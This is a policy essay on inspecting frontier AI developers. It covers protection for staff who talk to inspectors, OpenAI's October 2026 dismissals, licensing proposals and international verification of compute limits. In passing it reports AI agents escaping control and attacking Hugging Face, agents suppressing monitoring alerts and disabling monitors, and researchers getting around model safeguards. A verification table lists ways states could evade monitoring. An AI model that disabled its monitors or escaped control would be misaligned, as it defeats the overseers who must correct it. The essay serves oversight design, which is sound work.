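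Leaks of a reporter's identity are harder to count, because a company can work out who reported without telling anyone. The office should contact reporters again after six months and a year to ask whether their employer identified them and whether they suffered for it. It can also test its requests for information by giving a tester only the letter to the company and a staff directory. The tester should not be able to narrow the source down to a handful of people.

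An office without technical staff may fail to understand an excellent report. Harry Markopolos, one of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, repeatedly gave the SEC detailed evidence that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. The SEC opened several examinations and investigations, but inexperienced staff never checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades had taken place.

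To test for that kind of failure, which a count of specialists wouldn't reveal, an evaluator could send the office realistic reports about known flaws, mixed with harmless ones, and see which it pursues. After every serious incident, someone independent should also search the office's files for earlier warnings. For example, if an OpenAI employee had reported the poor supervision of model tests before the break-in at Hugging Face, the most useful figure would be how many days the report went unread.

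## Protecting employees who talk to inspectors

Employees who help an inspector usually do so because a manager asked them to. They find records, answer questions and explain logs, and most never contact a whistleblower office. METR depended on such employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed one of them, along with two colleagues, in a dispute partly about what staff may tell outsiders.

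### The October 2026 dismissals

News broke on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's independent one. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The news came two days after OpenAI signed the White House Accord and less than three weeks after Sam Altman welcomed the idea of embedding evaluators. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

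On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They also denied leaking to The Information concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access. According to Forlini and to Koch and his co-writers, each of the three separately described the reason they had heard for the dismissal.

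| Employee | Reason the employee reports hearing | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this orally, not in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
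| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and praised the three for their willingness to speak up. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations of clear policies. It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

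OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to a later report, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, used disappearing messages (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Greenblatt was one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. The three former employees say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

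A person leaking model designs would want disappearing messages, but so would researchers who worry about hackers, so their use doesn't settle the matter. Their main effect is to make it hard for either side to prove what the chats contained. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous about security, because one of its engineers had been arrested before the dismissals for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

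At the end of October the public still did not know which rules OpenAI thought each person had broken, what information it thought they had shared, or whether the Signal chats had anything to do with the inspection. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI to provide those facts by November 13 and to say whether it had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees who warned executives about poorly monitored tests before the break-in, as Constantin reported. An official who relies on a company's written answers can easily miss what its staff would reveal in conversation.

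OpenAI kept working with METR, one of the four assessors in its November program. The fear of narrower access looks better founded, since many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But the terms could have been just as narrow if the three had kept their jobs.

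### Why whistleblower law fits the case badly

Whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation or a danger to someone the law specifies. Korbak says he was only giving an invited inspector the information it needed. METR is also a private organization, while the protected recipients under California law and S. 1792 are mostly managers and public authorities. An employee who reported a dangerous gap in monitoring to the attorney general might therefore have a claim, but might have none if they reported it to an inspector the company invited.

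The fact that Korbak was doing his job matters less, because California's section 1102.5 protects a report of a violation even if making such reports is part of the employee's duties. Similarly, a federal appeals court held in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984) that the law protecting nuclear whistleblowers covered a quality-control inspector who raised safety problems inside the company, even though finding such problems was his job. A law on AI inspections could also protect employees whose job includes briefing inspectors.

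Motive is usually the hardest thing to prove in a retaliation case. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had recently objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discrimination, which she denied. To decide whether that was the real reason for the dismissal, a court would have to look at the timing, what managers wrote to one another, and how the company had treated others accused of similar conduct. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation in such a case is itself a warning to the remaining employees.

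If Korbak's and Balesni's accounts are accurate, OpenAI dismissed them for their contact with outsiders, so unlike the executive, they would not need to uncover a hidden motive. If the law protected cooperation with inspectors, they could probably show that their cooperation had contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that they broke a genuine confidentiality rule and that it would have dismissed them for that alone. Wang's case is closer to the executive's, because opening an email is unrelated to any inspection and a court would have to decide whether it was the real reason for the dismissal.

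OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner after he shared a document with outside researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that such discussions were within the company's norms and that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this. Staff may routinely depart from even a clear written confidentiality policy with their managers' knowledge. If a company then enforces the policy only against some people, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting secrets or getting rid of critics.

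### When staff hold back

Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the practical obstacles to outside reviews of AI companies, and note that other industries have faced such obstacles. They also cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. Both effects are plausible, and which one an inspector encounters probably depends a lot on how afraid employees are.

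When employees become less candid, an inspector is more likely to miss a problem that several of them know about. Suppose five of the people an inspector interviews know that a monitor was off for a week, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it. The inspector then has a 97% chance of hearing about it from at least one of them (1 − 0.5^5). If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10%, the inspector's chance falls to 41%. The inspector would need to interview 33 people who knew about the outage to get back to 97%, and there may not be that many. These figures assume that the employees decide independently, but they may all keep quiet if they all read about the same dismissal.

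To address such practical obstacles, Homewood and colleagues recommend measures from auditing, such as choosing a competent reviewer, appointing an internal liaison, and dividing and monitoring the reviewers' duties. Competence probably helps most when employees censor themselves, because a reviewer who knows what a normal monitoring log looks like may notice a missing week even if no employee mentions it. A liaison can spare employees from deciding alone what to hand over. But employees will say less if the liaison sits in on their interviews or works for the manager under review.

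Some security measures could discourage employees from speaking candidly. Homewood and colleagues suggest tracking which files reviewers read. This helps protect secrets, but if a reviewer goes straight from an interview to an obscure folder, the company may guess who mentioned it. OpenAI's attestation rule has a similar drawback. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something an employee said, OpenAI learns that someone on its staff said it.

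### Terms for an access agreement

Employees also need to know what they may say and what will happen if the company thinks they have said too much. The access agreement, which is the contract between the developer and the inspector, is a sensible place to settle both. It needs at least five terms, which the company should give to staff in plain words before the first interview. The first covers what they may share:

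> Staff may tell the inspectors anything about the subjects on the open list. They need written permission to share anything on the restricted list. If they are unsure, they can ask the access officer, which never counts as misconduct. The officer will answer within one working day.

For an inspection of monitoring, the open list might include monitoring rules, alerts, outages, incident records, and employees' own opinions of whether the system works. The restricted list might include model weights, architecture, training methods and customer data. The two lists can overlap, since an engineer explaining why a model's reasoning is hard to monitor might have to describe how the model works. In such cases the restricted list should take priority, and the inspector can ask the access officer for a summary that leaves out the design. To discourage the company from restricting everything, the inspector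 should be free to publish the categories on the restricted list. Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from his material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). With a list, an employee would not have to guess which details the company considers sensitive, and the company would have a definite rule to enforce.

Employees also need to be able to speak without their managers listening:

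> The inspectors choose which employees to interview and may speak to them alone. No manager or company lawyer will attend, or ask afterwards what anyone said. Employees may bring their own adviser.

US workplace-safety law already lets federal inspectors question employees in private. The company's best objection to private interviews is that an employee may be wrong about another team's work, with nobody in the room to correct the mistake. Inspectors can check important claims against records and, without naming the source, let the company respond before they publish. Confidential legal advice can go on the restricted list. Privacy will still be imperfect in a small inspection. METR's team spoke in depth with only nine OpenAI researchers about the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI could often have guessed who had said what. Asking more people the same questions makes guessing harder.

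If a dispute arises later, both sides will need a reliable record:

Staff and inspectors will discuss the inspection in person or on a channel that saves every message. The inspectors will log each document they receive, and the company may read that log. An independent custodian will keep the messages and interview notes and search them only to settle a specific allegation.

Private interviews would be pointless if the developer could read the interview notes whenever it liked. But a developer that suspects a leak has good reason to want answers fast, because a stolen secret can spread quickly. It can immediately check the document log to see which files left its control, and for anything else it can ask the custodian to search for a particular secret. To reduce the risk of someone stealing the archive, the developer could store it in encrypted form on its own premises while the custodian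 holds the key.

This term would also restrict employees. They could not discuss the inspection with an inspector in disappearing messages, even if the two were old friends, as people in the small field of AI safety often are. In return, an innocent employee facing an accusation could use the complete record in their defense, which they couldn't do with deleted messages.

The fourth term provides for a neutral decision before anyone loses their job:

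> Before dismissing an employee over contact with the inspectors, the company will tell the employee in writing which rule it thinks they broke and how. An arbiter whom the company and the inspectors chose in advance will decide within 14 days whether the employee broke it. Until the arbiter decides, the company may suspend the employee's access but will keep paying them.

A company can cut off a suspected spy's access within minutes and call the police if it suspects a crime, so it doesn't have to let the person keep working for two weeks. At the $557,000 median pay that Anthropic engineers report, two weeks' pay would cost about $21,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer. The arbiter would need to sign a confidentiality agreement and have enough technical help to understand the alleged secret. If the arbiter finds a breach, the company can choose the penalty.

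A company could avoid this procedure by giving a reason for the dismissal unrelated to the inspectors. The arbiter should therefore also hear from anyone who spoke to inspectors in the previous six months and believes this contributed to their dismissal. This would let an employee in Wang's position ask for a decision if she had recently taken part in an inspection. It would not have helped the executive OpenAI dismissed in January unless she had also spoken to inspectors. Her objection to a product launch is a matter for general whistleblower law.

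Finally, the agreement should ban punishment for cooperating:

> The company will not punish anyone for cooperating honestly with the inspectors, even if they make an honest mistake about what they may share. It will not take back equity they have earned. Employees can enforce this promise themselves.

Cooperating with inspectors should not excuse bad work. Managers may worry that a poor performer will volunteer for an interview to become impossible to fire, but the company could still dismiss that person for poor performance. The term also would not protect someone who deliberately gave away restricted material or lied to the inspectors. An employee could still expose a valuable secret by honest mistake, but the inspectors already have a duty of confidentiality, so the company can ask them to delete the material and keep it out of their report.

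The sentence about enforcement is essential because the employees do not sign the agreement. American courts generally let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right, so the agreement should state explicitly that employees have it. The inspectors should also be free to tell the public if the company removes one of their contacts during an inspection, even when they can't say why.

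A developer can still refuse these terms or decline to renew the agreement. Legislators could make the protection more durable by adding approved outside inspectors to the people who can receive a protected disclosure. They could also protect employees who answer an inspector's questions, even if the answers reveal no wrongdoing.

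## Combining insiders' reports with inspections and acting on them

Protecting employees who talk to inspectors or regulators reduces risk only if their information reaches an authority that can make the developer change something. A regulator might receive a tip, an incident report or an audit finding and send inspectors to check it. Their findings could then justify an order, a fine, a license condition or a halt to training. As of December 2026, the law provides for most of the early steps in this process but few of the later ones.

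| Step | What the law provides now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An insider tells an authority | Protected channels in California, New York, Illinois and the EU | Reliable protection for US contractors; an office with technical staff |
| A developer reports an incident | Duties in California and the EU, and in New York from January 2027 | Routine checks of those reports against internal logs |
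| An auditor reports a finding | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Compulsory audits in the rest of the United States |
| Officials inspect | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models; US officials can subpoena records | A right under any of these AI laws to enter a developer's premises |
| Officials order a fix | The European Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the EU market | A US regulator that can do this without suing |
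| Officials impose a fine | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, in the EU | State fines large enough to deter the biggest developers |
| Officials set license conditions | Nothing general | A licensing law |
| Officials halt training | Nothing, though a court could order it | An emergency power with quick review by a judge |

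Kolt and colleagues write that to use safety information from developers, a government body needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue for the fines in SB 53.

Suppose the contractor who found the disabled monitor reports it to California's attorney general on a Monday. The office can subpoena the monitor's logs, but the developer may spend weeks disputing the subpoena while the model keeps running. An inspectorate could order the developer to preserve the logs on Tuesday, get a warrant on Wednesday and have a specialist test the monitor on Thursday. By Friday it could order the developer to restore monitoring or stop using the model.

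The more an order would cost and the harder it would be for a court to undo, the more evidence an official should need to issue it. Preserving logs costs almost nothing, so one credible tip should be enough. An order to restore a monitor might require a tip and a matching gap in the logs. Halting a large training run could cost a developer millions of dollars, so an order to do so should require direct evidence of serious danger, expire after perhaps two weeks, and go before a judge within days. Officials can wait for a full hearing before imposing fines.

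### Why tips and inspections work better together

If *n* insiders know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability *p*, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, so 2% is used as an illustration. The table also shows the effect of adding an independent inspection with a 50% chance of finding the violation.

| Insiders who know | Chance of at least one report | Chance of a report, a finding or both |
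|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 82% |
| 10 | 18% | 59% |
| 3 | 6% | 53% |

With ten insiders, there is an 82% chance that none of them reports the violation and a 50% chance that the inspectors miss it. The chance of both is 41%, so there is a 59% chance that an insider reports the violation, the inspectors find it, or both.

These figures understate the value of combining the two, because a report without an inspection is only an allegation. Suppose inspectors confirm the violation 90% of the time when they have a tip and find it 50% of the time when they don't. With ten insiders, the regulator then has a 57% chance of getting confirmed evidence. Without inspectors, it might have an 18% chance of receiving a tip, which the company would then deny.

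Secrecy inside the company reduces *n*. A developer that limits knowledge of a project to ten people instead of fifty cuts the chance of a report from 64% to 18%, even if its only aim is to keep out spies.

Shared loyalties cause a different problem, because colleagues don't decide independently whether to report. They may be friends, believe in the same mission and hold equity that would lose value in a scandal. Suppose there is an even chance that a group of fifty is so loyal that nobody would report, and that otherwise each member has a 4% chance of reporting. Each member's average chance is still 2%, but the chance of at least one report is about 44%, down from 64% if they decided independently.

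As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know what happened in any one experiment. Raising *p*, each person's chance of reporting, from 2% to 5% would lift the chance of a report to 40% if ten people know, but only to 14% if three do. Better whistleblower protection therefore can't fully make up for a shrinking staff, and inspection becomes more important.

Automation could help inspectors, since AI agents leave logs where people might have had an unrecorded conversation. But *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to the state's attorney general, OpenAI had found that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If such tampering cut the inspectors' chance of success from 50% to 30%, the combined figure for three insiders would fall from 53% to 34%. Inspectors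 also depend on candid staff, so fear inside a company can weaken both inspections and insiders' reports.

### What authorities have done without inspectors

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Bonta had opened an investigation in early September and subpoenaed the company at the end of that month. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both of which apply to any business. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

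According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Many of the others may have fallen outside California's reporting rules, because under SB 53 a loss of control is by itself reportable only if it kills or injures someone. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

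Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

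Even if OpenAI's account of its cooperation is right, the state depended on the company for its most important number, 80. An inspector could have compared that number with OpenAI's incident logs and asked staff which cases the company had left out. The lawsuit may eventually give California similar access, since each side in a civil case can demand documents and testimony from the other, but the suit began four months after the attack.

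The state also drew on reports that OpenAI had published voluntarily, including one about the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Using such reports as evidence is legitimate, but it could lead other developers to publish less. Compulsory inspection would make the state less dependent on what companies choose to publish.

The possible fines are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled, which could make the total far larger. A court order on testing and monitoring would probably matter more than the fines, but the judge would need technical help to write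 it and someone to check that OpenAI complied.

Bonta already had something like a license condition. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing a Politico report, describes a binding agreement from 2025, when Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. California could demand these because OpenAI needed the state's approval. But an internal committee doesn't give the state independent information about the company, and after the attack Bonta still had to ask for documents.

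In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices to send Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. Through such demands, the FTC can compel executives to answer, which METR could never do at Anthropic. But the FTC's authority depends on harm to consumers, and a deception case depends on what the company told consumers. The FTC would have difficulty bringing a case over a dangerous internal model about which the company had made no promises.

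Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models. The FTC said it had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, but named only Anthropic. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agency is treating the company unfairly. Routine inspections of every frontier developer would make this easier to judge, because the regulator would have to explain any departure from the schedule.

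States have found it easier to act on harm to users. At least eight had already sued OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged effects on children and adults, according to Boone. In one case, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Users and their families can supply the conversations in these cases, whereas the developer holds most of the evidence about internal testing.

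Private groups also lack this evidence and, unlike a state, can't subpoena it before suing. On November 12, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A court is unlikely to order something so drastic without detailed evidence from inside the companies.

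### Permission before training or release

In all these cases the authorities acted after the event and had to prove that a company had done something wrong. Under approval regulation, a developer instead needs permission before it trains or releases a model, and has to show that the model meets the regulator's requirements. *Certified Safe* (2024) traces American approval regulation to a drug sold in 1937 that killed more than 100 people. Its maker had tested the drug's flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs.

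*Certified Safe* bases its proposal for AI mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. The proposal would cover models above a high training-compute threshold. Inspectors would need to establish different facts at each stage.

| Stage | What the developer and regulator do | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer describes the model, timetable, expected abilities and security; the regulator authorizes training | The security measures exist, and the planned computing power matches the application |
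| During training | They agree on requirements for release and an experiment to test each one | No hidden training run; abilities are not growing much faster than forecast |
| Before release | The developer performs the experiments and the regulator checks the results | The tested model is the one the developer will use; the tests were fair and the model did not deliberately underperform |
| After release | The developer follows conditions on use and continued safety measures | Safeguards still work, and later changes have not made the tests obsolete |

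The first decision is the hardest to base on evidence, because the model does not exist yet. Inspectors can check locks, access lists and chip records, but the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Tests on checkpoints are therefore essential, since a regulator could pause training if the model greatly exceeded the forecast.

Clean tests can't prove that a model is safe to release. Even 3,000 clean transcripts are consistent with a violation rate of 0.1%. A workable license would therefore have to specify which failures matter, how often the regulator would tolerate them and how confident the inspectors must be. *Certified Safe* describes drawing up the list of requirements and designing reliable experiments to test them as major unsolved challenges.

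A developer could also use a finished model internally without permission. Inspectors might find unexplained computing power, and employees might report the use. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends strengthening whistleblower protections before any approval system begins.

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for powers of this kind, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

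- **The SAFE AI Act**, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It could also limit how fast a developer's models improve.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a license for each advanced model before release and rely on independent organizations to verify safety.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also use independent organizations but set no binding federal safety standards.

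None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering such an override as recently as September, along with a power to block unsafe models. SAFE handles internal models best, because a license needed only for release doesn't cover a model the developer keeps to itself.

A more radical House bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on advanced AI. Developers would have to give it complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Such penalties might deter a company from hiding a training run, but they might also make employees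 who took part in a hidden run afraid to report it. The law would therefore need to offer leniency to those who came forward.

Sponsors can reintroduce these bills once the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, begins in early January. A president who opposes licensing could still veto any bill that passes.

### The case against an inspection regime

The Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. But it also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that month that it would need export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's licensing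 system would in effect formalize what the administration is already doing. If they are right, the choice is partly between published rules and case-by-case decisions, which are harder for companies to challenge.

OpenAI would not let evaluators block a release. This is narrower than its position in 2023, when, according to *Certified Safe*, both Altman and Amodei supported approval regulation. OpenAI now argues that a new institution should build expertise before taking on more duties, and that safety depends on several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". These are good reasons to limit the power to block at first, but not to rule it out permanently. OpenAI also wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", which is hard to reconcile with letting each lab decide whether to release its own models.

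OpenAI's proposal might also miss incidents that happen during testing. It would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models during a test. Unless the law counted such testing as deployment, the proposal might not have required a report of the attack.

Anthropic favors compulsory audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. One objection is that nobody has defined self-improvement clearly enough to regulate it. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and who would decide that a model was safe enough to help develop its successor. Lorica would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. Those laws can deal with a harmful medical chatbot, but California's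 experience suggests that they show officials little of what happens before a model is released. Legislators could avoid part of the definition problem by regulating what inspectors can check, such as which models may launch training runs without a person's approval.

Inspections have fixed costs, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up. For now, thresholds such as SB 53's $500 million in revenue mostly solve this problem, because only about five companies are clearly at the frontier. But better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. A fixed compute threshold would then miss some dangerous models, while a lower one would cover smaller firms and harmless models. Regulators could use compute only to decide which models to test briefly, then reserve full inspection for those that show dangerous abilities.

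An inspectorate with five companies to watch would be at risk of regulatory capture, because its staff would get to know the companies' staff well and many might hope to work there. Aviation illustrates the danger. *Certified Safe* noted in 2024 that American commercial flights had seen only two deaths since 2010. But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Assigning inspectors at random and limiting moves between the inspectorate and the companies would help. Insiders can provide a further check if they are able to report a lenient inspector to someone outside the inspectorate, such as a legislative committee or an inspector general.

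**False reassurance.** Passengers had reason to believe that a certified plane was safe, and people could make the same mistake about an inspected AI developer. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious violation. If an inspection with a 50% detection rate finds nothing, that chance falls only to 11% (0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9). If ten insiders each had a 2% chance of reporting a violation, their silence lowers it further, but only to about 9%. The best response is to publish the detection rate with the finding, estimating the rate from the share of planted problems that inspectors catch. Inspectors should also say which questions they didn't examine.

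**Slower innovation.** Waiting for approval can delay useful products, and a mistaken refusal can keep one off the market for years. Inspectors can shorten the wait by testing checkpoints while training continues. OpenAI would go further and let a developer release a model if the government missed its deadline. The 1938 US drug law had a similar weakness, because it gave officials only 60 days to reject a drug. Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking its maker for more data. The drug caused severe birth defects abroad, and in 1962 Congress extended the limit to 180 days. An AI regulator should have deadlines too, but if it misses one, a judge could decide whether the model's risks justify a short extension.

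The most difficult objection to answer is that evidence can arrive too late, because a model can do damage in hours and an inspection takes days at best. The Hugging Face attack was over in about two and a half days. Laws are even slower. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, and at the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, that is enough time for progress that used to take three years. The draft partly addresses this by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost immediately.

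A license could also require a developer to pause a model automatically under conditions agreed in advance, such as when its monitors stop working for more than an hour or when agents gain access to a system outside their test. The developer would then have to show why the model should restart, rather than officials having to prove why it should stop. Inspectors could test the pause mechanism beforehand, and insiders could report anyone who switched it off.

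## Inspecting across borders under an international agreement

A national law can stop domestic developers from training a dangerous model, but it can't stop developers in other countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafts an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work toward superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to control it. The researchers concede that the political will for such a halt does not exist yet, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026)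 calls the text only an example of such an agreement. The draft is still useful for working out what inspectors would have to do, because neither government is likely to give up such a valuable technology without checking that the other has too.

### What the parties would have to verify

Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody was training a model above the computing limit, hiding a computing site or doing forbidden research. MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover models well behind today's best.

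Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At 40% of their maximum speed, a realistic rate for training, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. They would take only 18 days to perform 10^22, so owners of small unmonitored clusters could still carry out runs that the agreement is meant to make visible to inspectors.

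Forbidden research is the hardest of the three to detect. The draft bans work that makes AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as designing more efficient chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track who employs them, and place embedded auditors in high-risk organizations such as former AI companies. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, few enough to follow. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. But a few people with ordinary computers could explore a new approach to AI without attracting attention. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also acknowledged that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from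 dangerous work.

The draft has another gap, which has grown since November 2025. It restricts training but leaves people mostly free to use existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that this will no longer be enough once a model can do much of the work of AI research, and AI already appears to be driving much of the speedup that METR found at Anthropic. An agreement signed now would probably also have to verify what existing models are used for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

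### Six layers of verification

The most detailed technical plan is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND. Baker and colleagues assume that each state declares its large computing sites and what it used them for. A verifier, which could be a rival state or an international body, then has to confirm four things: the declared work happened as described, it followed the rules, the declared sites ran no other large jobs, and there are no undeclared sites. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks, so the system is only about as reliable as that check. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months.

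They describe six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | What it detects | How a state could evade it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | False claims about what a chip did | Hack the chips, or plant a flaw during manufacturing | Some features exist but are probably hackable |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Encrypt the traffic, or use connections the taps miss | The strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
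| Power meters and other sensors | Chips that use more power or time than the declared work needs | Fake training records, or keep hidden work within the margin of error | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that an insider knows about | Use a few loyal people and keep everyone else uninformed | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another or the declarations | Rehearse the answers | Could start soon |
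| National intelligence | Any violation, even without the state's cooperation | Vet and watch everyone involved | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Features built into chips would give verifiers the clearest view. Each chip could sign a record of the code and data it used, and a sealed part of the chip could run tests on a model without revealing the model to the verifier. But such features have a poor security history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. If existing chips proved impossible to secure, they would have to be replaced, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

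Taps and sensors are separate devices, which both sides could take apart to look for hidden spying equipment. With sensors, the verifier would also rerun random segments of the declared training on computers that both sides guard, and check that the results roughly match. The verifier would then compare the declared work with the power the site used. If the chips drew enough power for 100 days of training and the state declared 80, the state would have to explain the other 20. A small discrepancy could be a measurement error, so a very large site could hide a significant amount of work within the margin of error. With a 5% margin, the owner of 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000, enough to perform 10^24 operations in about six days.

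Neither device can find an undeclared site. To address this, Baker and colleagues would track each chip from factory to destruction, or build servers that stop working without regular permission. Chips already sold are a problem for both methods.

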